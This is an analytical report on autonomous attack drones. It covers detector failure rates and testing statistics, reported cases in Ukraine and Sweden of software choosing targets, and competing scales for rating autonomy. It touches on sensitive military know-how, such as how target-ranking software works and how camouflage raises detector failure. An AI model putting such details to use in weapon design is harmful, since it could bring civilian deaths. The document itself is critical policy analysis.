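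A detector with a fixed threshold can also miss more objects when conditions change. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold on clear daytime road images so that a detector missed 20 percent of objects. With the same threshold at night, it missed between 28 and 36 percent. Lowering the threshold could bring the misses back down to 20 percent, but only with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

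In a second collection of images, which included fog, rain, snow and sand, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses below 20 percent with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. So adjusting the threshold is a reasonable remedy only in some cases. It also requires the vehicle to identify the weather, and the team's software for estimating the weather from the camera could not reliably detect fog.

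Developers can recalibrate the scores if they have labelled images from the new conditions. This makes the scores more accurate but does not improve detection. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in synthetic fog in which recalibration cut the error in the scores by almost half, although the fog still impaired detection. Recalibration would still be useful in a weapon, because a detector with accurate scores would at least reject more of the objects it can't identify.

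### What a test can prove

Suppose a developer wants to show that a drone picks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The drone completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

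(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, it takes considerably more trials to show the same rate.

| Failure rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
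| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 47,400 |

A drone that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not negligible for a weapon in mass use. It would mean about ten wrong targets in 10,000 flights, and Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months.

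The bound also assumes that the trials represent real use, which is much harder to arrange than a large number of trials. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so they hardly count as separate trials. The aerial footage in Liezenga and colleagues' test had 654 frames from 13 videos. If a detector made no mistakes on this footage, the upper bound on its failure rate would be somewhere between 0.5 percent, which treats every frame as an independent trial, and 21 percent, which treats each video as a single trial.

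A good overall result also does not establish reliability in every condition. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the test shows only that the failure rate in fog is below about 10 percent, not below 0.1 percent.

Frequent updates weaken the bound because it applies only to the model that was tested. A retrained model may have lost an ability that the old one had, as YOLO11 did on the ground. If developers retrain every week, they need 3,000 new trials a week, or about 430 a day, to keep the same assurance. Running recorded footage through the new model is a sensible check that takes minutes, but it only tests the model on past conditions. If developers also keep adjusting the model until it passes, the result is no longer a good guide to how the model will perform on new footage.

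Butler and colleagues also expect traditional testing to become infeasible for huge fleets of civil drones whose models change continuously. They recommend proving the most critical parts separately and monitoring the drones in service. Monitoring is harder with a one-way attack drone because it destroys itself and much of the evidence of what it hit.

An enemy weakens the bound further by deliberately changing the conditions. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary encounters, as measured in the test, and in 30 percent of encounters with a new kind of camouflage. If the enemy uses that camouflage in only 5 percent of encounters, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent, 16 times the rate in the test. Once the camouflage works, the enemy also has strong reason to use it more often.

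### How people compare

CSIS argues that an imperfect machine can still do better than a tired pilot working from a blurred picture. It points to human operators' fatigue, stress and differences in skill, and states that AI detects and classifies targets faster and more accurately than people do.

CSIS gives no error rates for that claim, though. Its best-known figures, the hit rates with and without autonomous navigation, measure how often drones reached their targets, but not whether the pilot or the software had identified those targets correctly. The soldiers disagree about whether people or software spot more.

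The detector studies also don't show how the software compares with a pilot who has only a few seconds before an attack. They measure it against labels that people made or checked carefully, with plenty of time. Eker and colleagues, for example, verified all their labels by hand.

A fair comparison would give pilots and software the same flights and the same few seconds, and count missed targets and false alarms separately for each. Each side would have to judge about 3,800 independent objects to reliably distinguish an error rate of 3 percent from one of 2 percent. The pilots should see the video as it arrives over the link, since the software has the advantage of seeing the image before transmission degrades it. They should also have whatever information about the area they would normally have.

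Human pilots and onboard models would not be equally safe even if they had the same error rate. Pilots differ, so they make different mistakes at different times. If a model confuses one kind of farm trailer with a rocket launcher, every drone that carries the model can make the same mistake on the same day. But one software update can also correct all of those drones, provided that somebody notices the mistake.

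The comparison also depends on what would happen without the machine. A remotely steered drone that loses its link normally does not attack. A drone that selects its own target after losing its link adds attacks that would not otherwise have happened, including mistaken ones.

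## Documented cases in which the machine chose the target

In March 2025 a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine. About a year later, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar judged that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that another Russian drone had killed three civilians after software chose its final target.

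To show that a machine chose the target, an investigator must establish that nobody could steer the drone or approve the attack during the flight, and that the software picked an object nobody had designated before launch. The first is much easier to prove, because a missing antenna is visible in the wreckage. But a drone without an antenna may be flying to a point that a person marked on a map, as many cruise missiles do.

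| Case | What people fixed in advance | What the software chose | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station and the kinds of object to attack | The object to hit at the station, reportedly a propane tank | Strong for the hardware, moderate for the choice of target |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Unclear, beyond the software and the launch | Individual targets | Moderate; Bondar calls full autonomy "likely" |
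| Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, 2024 | The search area | Anything it found there | Weak: one manufacturer's account |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Not public | Targets of an undisclosed kind | Fairly good that the tests took place, but no details |
| Swedish trial, January 2026 | The area, the ranking criteria and the launch | One of several objects | Good for how it worked, weak for how reliably |

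### The Zaporizhzhia attack

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing attack model, flew toward the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Bondar, the Molniya began as a "garage" project of civilian engineers and volunteers, and the Russian state later paid for mass production. One of the six headed for a petrol station but failed to clear an apartment building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

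Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and describes how the Ukrainian side thinks such an attack works. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. The drone stays on course by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the destination, the software looks for objects it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picks one to hit.

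Some parts of this account rest on hardware that outsiders have seen, and other parts are inference.

| Claim | Basis | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of this type carried a camera and a computer but no antenna | Wreckage | Ukrainian investigators, who showed two of the drones to reporters |
| The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin | Wreckage | Nvidia, from the reporters' photographs |
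| The computer held terrain images and code listing the kinds of target | Data on the module | Ukrainian experts |
| The six drones sent no radio signals | Monitoring during the attack | Ukrainian air-defence officials |
| Operators had set the petrol station as the destination | Probably inferred from the stored images and the flight path | Ukrainian officials |
| The software chose a propane tank | Inferred from the code and the destination | Ukrainian officials |

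The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody steered the drones by radio. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antennas and send no radio signals, but its wreckage should include a cable spool, and the reports don't mention one.

Neither observation shows that software chose a target, though. A drone that follows a stored route to a fixed point needs no antenna, and it could use the same Nvidia module to match terrain images. The case for target selection therefore depends on the code. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the object-recognition software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of object it was set to detect. That list is evidence of what the software could do, but it doesn't prove that the software had already found a tank when the drone hit the wall.

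The Ukrainian explanation makes technical sense. Although an operator could have marked a stationary propane tank on a satellite picture and left the software nothing to choose, map matching can be off by tens of metres, enough to miss the tank and hit the car wash. Recognising the tank on arrival would correct the error.

A bigger weakness is that the fatal drone is poorly documented. Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in The New York Times's article. Other summaries of the article differ on where the computers came from. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places them in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Tu.no also reports that investigators examined wreckage from this attack and several others. The six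 drones were probably of the same type, since they flew together and all kept radio silence, but this too is an inference.

All the investigators belong to the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in showing that Russia puts American chips into autonomous weapons. Ukrainian officials have also discussed loosening their own limits on such weapons, which is easier to defend if Russia used them first. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, so there is no Russian account to compare. Nvidia's confirmation is more credible because the company gains nothing from it. Nvidia told Yildirim that the modules are consumer products and that it cannot track them after a sale, which does not explain how they reached Russia.

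Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, people made a fairly specific choice. They picked the petrol station, and the software picked what Tom's Hardware calls the "final aim point". This resembles the dispute over the sensor fuzed weapon. Someone who accepts Scharre's side of it could say that the Russian operators chose the target and the software only chose which part of it to hit. The ICRC's approach would make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a sensor match determined which object it attacked. (Where the drone ranks on a scale of autonomy levels depends on the same question.)

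The three people died because the drone hit an apartment building on its way to a target in a city, not because a model mistook them or the building for a propane tank. A more accurate detector would not have prevented the deaths. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building, although pilots also crash.

Bondar told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower wording is better because the broader claim, read literally, can't be right, since mines also kill without a human in the loop.

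### The V2U

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing Molniyas with AI over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Before the July attack on the city, Ukrainian specialists had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Bondar's finding from April concerns a different Russian attack drone, the V2U.

Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication components an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition and decision software. Bondar also reports that, on the battlefield, the drones flew under jamming, selected targets independently and moved in coordinated groups, apparently by recognising visual markings on one another. Recognising markings would let the drones stay together without sending signals that an enemy could jam or detect.

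The hardware supports the claim that nobody controlled the V2U in flight. It is harder to tell from the ground whether the drone chose its own target, because a dive on a parked truck looks the same whether the software found the truck or somebody entered its coordinates an hour earlier. A hit on a moving vehicle would be much better evidence, since nobody could have known its position in advance.

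Bondar checked her findings against more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists on the Russian military. Much of the technical evidence still comes from Ukraine, but Ukrainian specialists do not find autonomy in every Russian drone they open. The makers of the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance and strike drone, advertised growing autonomy, yet the specialists found that recovered Orions lacked the advanced computers such autonomy usually requires. Bondar concluded that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated assistance. This makes the opposite finding about the V2U more credible.

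She also writes that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", which seems to conflict with her later statement that the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first documented ones. Both can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if the evidence linking earlier deaths to autonomous targeting was too weak to count as documentation.

Her two CSIS studies need not contradict each other either. The first described the war around the end of 2024, and the second drew on another year of evidence. Even the second claims only that Russia has put narrow AI functions into cheap drones so that they can work without a connection. It does not claim that Russia has automated the whole process of finding targets and planning attacks.

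### Ukraine's own tests

A Ukrainian test may have come before any of the Russian cases. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. The magazine published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Ukraine used ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drones flew to the front line and loitered for about ten minutes before switching to what Kokhanovskyy called "terminator mode", according to Wilkins in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*. In this mode, the software was meant to attack any target it detected in a set area. The drones had no communications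 link and sent back no video. Ukrainian soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People set the area and the time, and the software chose everything else. The software had a much broader choice than picking a tank at a petrol station. People did not even specify a kind of military target, at least according to Kokhanovskyy, who said that everything the drone sees "will be killed".

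The reported result doesn't support such confidence. If the inspection found everything the drones had hit, ten drones accounted for about three targets. Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't cover the other drones, which may have found nothing, missed, or hit something that nobody saw. Internetua's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) ("Ukraine held a test in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers") notes that it is also unclear how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and attacking targets. For a weapon that attacks whatever it finds, any unaccounted-for attacks matter at least as much as the successful ones, since they could have hit Ukrainian soldiers or civilians.

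It isn't certain that the drones killed the soldiers, either. Artillery, mines or ordinary drones could also have killed them and wrecked the truck near Chasiv Yar in 2024. There was no video from the attack, so the pilots who came later could only infer the cause. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes this as a general problem with such weapons, which can leave investigators without operator logs or video.

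The only source for this account is a man who makes drones, speaking two years after the event, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The embassy setting of the press event makes outright invention less likely, because an embassy would be unlikely to welcome a false story that its country had broken its own rules. Still, Wilkins's title goes too far in calling the killings "confirmed". ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) ("AI is said to have killed soldiers on its own for the first time") more accurately treats them as a weapons maker's claim.

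If the test happened, it took place before CSIS reported that there was no full autonomy on the battlefield. One secret trial of ten drones is compatible with that finding, which concerned the systems Ukrainian forces were using.

An earlier claim, about the civil war in Libya, has similar gaps. A UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones there "were programmed to attack targets" without a data connection to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the report leaves it unclear whether these drones killed anyone. The description of their programming is evidence of a capability, and the public did not get to see an attack in either Libya or Bakhmut.

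Ukraine's tests in Crimea are better sourced but described in even less detail. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently. A former minister has little reason to invent a claim that fits so poorly with his country's official position. He is also enthusiastic about the technology. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he describes systems that attack independently as the next stage of military development, followed by battles between AI-controlled drones.

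It is not public which drones Ukraine tested in Crimea, how many it used, or what they were looking for. Yildirim reports that the tests caused no civilian casualties, which leaves open whether soldiers died, whereas Meduza writes that no deaths have been reported at all.

It is unclear whether the tests broke Ukrainian rules, because sources describe the rules differently. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. That can't be the whole rule, because Ukraine's lock-on drones use AI in that stage. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final targeting of humans, which would allow tests against radars or empty vehicles but not the 2024 test. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Internetua said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

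### The Swedish trial

The best technical description of a drone choosing its own target comes from a test-range trial in January 2026, which the press reported that September. The trial took place during a three-day event that the arms company BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga, Sweden. Scaleout Systems supplied the software. According to 24 Канал, researchers from Uppsala University started Scaleout in 2018 to bring machine learning to civilian trucks.

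Internetua's *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026) reports that a small drone detected several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by but never took over. The title of Amir (2026) begins *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

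Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software chooses a target. The software gives each detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for each mission, and keeps a ranked list. The drone pursues the top-ranked object. If a more valuable one comes into view, the drone can switch to it without asking a human. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to where it last saw the target and looks again.

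This is an example of the kind of rule that distinguishes target selection from lock-on. The person who pressed the button could not be sure which vehicle the drone would attack, and the first detection and first choice could both change.

The published accounts differ on some details. Scaleout's article names the drone as the Airolit S1, while Internetua's report names it as BAE's ALMA. Scaleout's article lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the targets, but no engineering vehicle, although one may have stood in for a more valuable type. It also opens with a drone that has no network connection, while Internetua reports that the connection stayed up throughout. Both may be true, since the software can ignore a link that a safety pilot keeps open. Both sources could also be mixing up several flights from the same event. BAE's own press release on the event doesn't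 mention the strike.

Scaleout reports that the system worked at −18 °C and in heavy fog, which made detection difficult. It does not report how many objects the software missed or misidentified. One successful strike is very weak evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. A closed range also has no farm trucks, ambulances or evacuees, so a detector has few chances to raise false alarms.

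The trial does show that the job needs little hardware. The drone carried a Jetson Orin Nano, the cheapest of the Orin modules compared earlier, and a very small detector from the YOLO family. The Russian Molniyas also used Orin modules, and neither case depended on a large AI model.

### Systems that still wait for approval

Other projects use much of the same automation but have a human decide at the stage where the Swedish drone applied its ranking. One is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril developed for the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" project, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. According to Small Wars Journal, the programme builds legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start. Software can do more and more of the sensing and coordination, but a human makes the final decision to use force.

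For the YFQ-44A, people set the limits in advance and must also approve the attack, so the software makes some choices but not the decision to attack. This account comes from a description of policy and design, which is good evidence of what the Air Force wants but can't show how carefully a busy fighter pilot would examine each request.

In a smaller test in Florida in the same month as the Swedish one, one operator commanded three strike drones at once and destroyed three separate targets with live warheads, according to the drone software company Auterion (2026). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, so the test reduced the number of people per drone without letting software choose the targets. However, it involved only three targets, and each further drone leaves the operator less time for each decision.

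Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs humans only at the last step, and adds "For now." A requirement for human approval can be set in software, and the maker can later remove it.

That also makes such a requirement hard to verify from outside. The Molniya and the V2U attracted attention because they had no means of contacting an operator. If a drone has a working antenna, investigators cannot tell from its wreckage whether anyone approved the attack. The publicly known cases therefore probably overrepresent drones without a link. The Hornet is hard to classify because most of its strikes reportedly rely on AI guidance and targeting, which could mean anything from lock-on to a free choice of target.

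No case from October or November 2026 seems to have become public yet. That is only weak evidence that none occurred, because The New York Times published its findings on Zaporizhzhia seven weeks after the attack, and the test near Bakhmut stayed secret for two years.

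## How autonomy levels are defined and compared

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also states that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on board a vehicle. The two statements use different standards. The V2U apparently flies and picks targets without an operator. End-to-end autonomy, as Bondar and Mande describe it, requires more of the machine, which must plan the route, find the target and work out how to strike it once people give it a goal.

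Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to replace such labels with scales. The scales measure different things, so a weapon can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how a person on the surface and a computer could share control of a submerged vehicle and its arms and sensors. They described ten ways to divide the work.

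| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one, which the human can ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
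| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
| 8 | The same, but it tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The same, but the computer determines whether the human should know |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 upward, the human can no longer stop the action.

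The steps between levels are very unequal. Going from 5 to 6 removes the need for approval, which is an enormous change in a weapon, while going from 7 to 8 only changes who gets a report. The numbers are therefore ranks, like places in a race, and averaging them makes little sense. The scale also has no level that quite describes a drone with no communications link, because the upper levels are defined for machines that can report when required.

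Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and that year he co-wrote their best-known revision.

### Rating four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each function has its own rating, from fully manual to fully automatic.

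Rating each function separately distinguishes systems that a single number would lump together. A drone with lock-on has little automation in the first three functions and a lot in the fourth. The US Army's aided target recognition, which leaves the decision to a soldier, has nearly the opposite profile. Describing both as "about half automated" would tell a commander almost nothing about which functions the machine performs.

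Experiments support treating the functions separately. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were significantly larger under manual control than under either kind of automation. Responses in a monitoring task were faster with partial automation than with full automation, and the study recommends that pilots keep control of the final release. It measured tracking and reaction, but not whether the pilots released weapons at the right targets.

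A simulation experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that having the computer carry out the actions helped people most when the automation worked, but made it harder for them to recover when it failed. So even for one function, the best level of automation depends on how often the machine fails.

### ALFUS: adding the difficulty of the job

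*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates autonomy on more than independence from humans. It gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but which hardly anybody would call highly autonomous. The framework came out of 17 workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had held since 2003 with government agencies and their contractors.

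ALFUS has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Each runs from 0 to 10, with descriptions for five bands.

| Score | What the human does | Mission | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steers by remote control | The simplest tasks | Static and simple |
| 1–3 | Decides and sets waypoints; interacts 66–95% of the time | Single skills or subsystems | Static and simple, low risk |
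| 4–6 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals; 36–65% | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited replanning | Dynamic but simple |
| 7–9 | Sets strategic goals, and the machine reports back; 6–35% | Tasks for a team, with much replanning | Highly dynamic, complex and hostile |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Missions for several teams, planned in real time | The smallest margin for error |

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices available to the machine by the number of correct ones. In a flat field where every direction is fine, complexity is 1. At a junction where one road in four leads to the destination, it is 4. If there is no correct choice, it is infinite. Workshop participants also discussed rating how hard a correct choice is to carry out, because a bridge may be the obvious way forward but barely wider than the vehicle.

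The same ratio can describe target selection if it is taken as the number of objects in an area divided by the number of real targets. The ratio is 100 if 100 of the 10,000 objects along a road are real targets, and 2 if half the objects over a trench line are real targets. The same detector's alarms are less trustworthy when the ratio is higher.

Large parts of ALFUS remained unfinished. Several measures had no scale, and workshop participants had not agreed on how to weight them. They disagreed about whether a mission is equally complex for a person and a machine. They also wondered whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs a human.

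The scope of ALFUS is also awkward for modern weapons such as one-way attack drones, which are uncrewed aircraft used like missiles. ALFUS covers uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines, as well as "unattended munitions", but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery.

### Scales for cars, commercial drones and spacecraft

Carmakers use the autonomy levels in J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reduces these levels to three criteria: where and when the system may operate (its "operational design domain"), who drives, and who takes over if something goes wrong.

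At level 0 the driver does everything except for brief automatic interventions such as emergency braking. Software handles either steering or speed at level 1, and both at level 2, while the driver keeps watching. A level 3 car drives itself in defined conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, but a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4 the car also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. Level 5 is the same but isn't limited to defined conditions.

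A higher level does not necessarily mean a harder driving task, because the level applies only under the defined conditions. A driverless shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace can be level 4, while a car with the probably harder task of handling motorway traffic is only level 3 if it needs a driver ready to take over. Levels describe features rather than whole cars, so the same car may have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature for car parks.

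Drone Industry Insights, a German market research firm, published a similar scale for commercial drones in 2019. At level 0 the pilot does everything. At level 1 the drone controls at least one vital function, and at level 2 it can take over heading and altitude in some conditions. At level 3 it can perform every function in certain conditions, with the pilot as a fallback. At level 4 the pilot is out of the loop, and the drone must have backup systems so that it keeps flying if one fails. Level 5 drones would also plan their own flights and learn.

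The requirement for backup systems makes sense for a drone flying over a city, but it is an odd way to rate a cheap attack drone. Such a drone can operate without any pilot involvement and still fall short of level 4 because it has no backups.

Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, apply the same pattern to satellites. A level 0 satellite can switch itself to a safe mode when something is wrong, and people on the ground do the rest. At level 1 it keeps them informed of its status, and at level 2 it proposes remedies for problems. At level 3 it carries out those remedies without asking, but people must still approve its mission plans. At level 4 it also carries out its mission plans without approval and reports the results. A level 5 satellite sets its own mission goals, with occasional oversight.

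Baker and Phillips reviewed scales from surgery, factories, telecommunications and other fields, and found that nearly all of them describe a machine gradually taking over a human's authority. Two of the three axes in ALFUS, one of the scales they reviewed, measure complexity, so they are wrong to write that none of the scales makes complexity explicit. They leave complexity out of their own levels and defer it to later work.

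### The categories in US policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target, not by numbered levels, and this classification helps determine which weapons need approval from senior officials. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The full definition, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which have a human on the loop, so supervision does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

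A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and prioritise possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. This category includes most homing missiles, as well as target lock-on.

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided ones as an example. An FPV drone that a pilot controls over a fibre-optic cable for the whole flight fits that description well.

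These definitions may change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In November, Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 version.

### Four weapons on every scale

The table below applies the wording of each scheme to four weapons. No official body has rated them this way, and some of the ratings are debatable. The lock-on drone has lost its link after the pilot confirmed the target, and the drone with target selection never had a link. The ship's gun is similar to the American Phalanx, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, though the crew can stop it. The ALFUS ratings are for drones attacking along a road with civilian traffic and a gun firing over open sea, and a mission counts as equally complex whoever performs it.

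| Scheme | Remotely steered drone | Drone with lock-on | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Drone with target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | 1 | 1 for choosing the target, at least 7 for steering | 6, or 7 if the crew has no time to stop it | 10 |
| Four functions (2000): acquire / analyse / decide / act | Low / low / low / low | Low / low / low / high | High / high / high / high | High / high / high / high |
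| ALFUS: human independence | 0 | 1–3 | 7–9 | 10 |
| ALFUS: mission complexity | 4–6 | 4–6 | 1–3 | 4–6 |
| ALFUS: environmental complexity | 7–9 | 7–9 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Car levels (SAE J3016) | 0 | 0, then closest to 4 after lock-on | Does not apply, since the gun drives nothing | Closest to 4 |
| Drone-industry levels (2019) | 0 or 1 | 2 for the flight as a whole | Does not apply | 3 or 4 |
| Spacecraft levels (2025) | 0 | 0, with one ability from level 3 | 4, for its single task | 4, except that it cannot report |
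| US directive | Outside it, if the drone counts as a hand-guided munition | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |

The remotely steered drone ranks at or near the bottom of every scheme, and the drone with target selection at or near the top, except on the two ALFUS axes that rate the job rather than the machine's independence. The schemes differ mostly in where they place the two weapons in between.

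### Why the rankings disagree

Adding the ALFUS scores into a single total can hide how much a weapon depends on a person. Using the middle of each band, the lock-on drone gets 2 for human independence, 5 for its mission and 8 for its surroundings, for a total of 15. The automatic gun gets 8, 2 and 5, also totaling 15, even though a person picks every target for the drone and none for the gun. The remotely steered drone gets 13, only slightly less than the gun.

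Huang and colleagues thought a single index was too simple to convey autonomy, and left open whether adding up scores this way is useful at all. One of their examples, a set of scores that adds up to 15, happens to match the gun's scores exactly.

The lock-on drone's rating also depends on which function the scale measures. On the 1978 scale, it is at level 1 for choosing the target and at level 7 or higher for steering. ALFUS suggests measuring the share of the mission during which people interact with the machine. If a drone covers 10 kilometres at 20 metres per second and software flies the last 500 metres, the pilot is active for 475 of the 500 seconds, or 95 percent of the flight, so the drone gets a very low score for independence. But this measure gives the last 25 seconds only 5 percent of the weight, even though the pilot can no longer abort during them if the truck turns out to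 be an ambulance.

Autonomy scales for vehicles rate movement but not targeting, so a drone that delivers blood samples without a pilot could have the same level as one that hunts for tanks. By contrast, the US directive's classification depends only on how the weapon selects and engages targets, so a drone that finds its own way for 500 kilometres to a refinery that planners chose is semi-autonomous.

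People rating the same function can still assign different levels if they disagree on what counts as the target. On the 1978 scale, the Zaporizhzhia drone was at level 1 for choosing its target if the target was the petrol station, and at level 10 if it was the propane tank. No scale can settle this, because raters have to decide what the target was before they can assign a level.

Some schemes rate what a machine is able to do, and others rate what people allow it to do. A gun like the Phalanx also has a mode in which a person must approve firing. Switching to that mode lowers it from level 6 to level 5 on the 1978 scale, although its radar, software and ammunition stay the same. Anduril's YFQ-44A must wait for a human decision before it uses force, so it is also at level 5, regardless of what its software could do without that rule. SAE's levels likewise depend on the role the carmaker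 assigns to the driver, so two cars with equally good software can have different levels if only one maker accepts responsibility for the driving.

The difference between what a drone can do and what it is permitted to do matters most when permission can change during a flight. Lundgren and Wood imagine an armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight, whose supervisors switch it to strike mode after it finds the enemy. They argue that it was an autonomous weapon all along. That seems right for a government deciding what to buy or ban, because the drone has the ability from the start. But a commander needs to know the current mode to judge what the drone might do in the next minute. Huang and colleagues separate a nominal autonomy level from the level at a given moment for much the same reason, but they do not work out how to use the two together.

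Finally, most scales ignore the surroundings. The gun and the drone with target selection have identical profiles on the four functions, and a finer scale for the decision would separate them only because the crew can stop the gun. The bigger difference is in their surroundings, because little else over open sea looks like a missile flying toward the ship at high speed, while many things on a road look like an army truck. Of the schemes in the table, only ALFUS scores this. SAE's defined conditions partly account for the surroundings, because a level 4 car must not drive itself outside those conditions, but an enemy has no reason to keep a weapon within the conditions its makers planned for.

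### Whether levels are worth keeping

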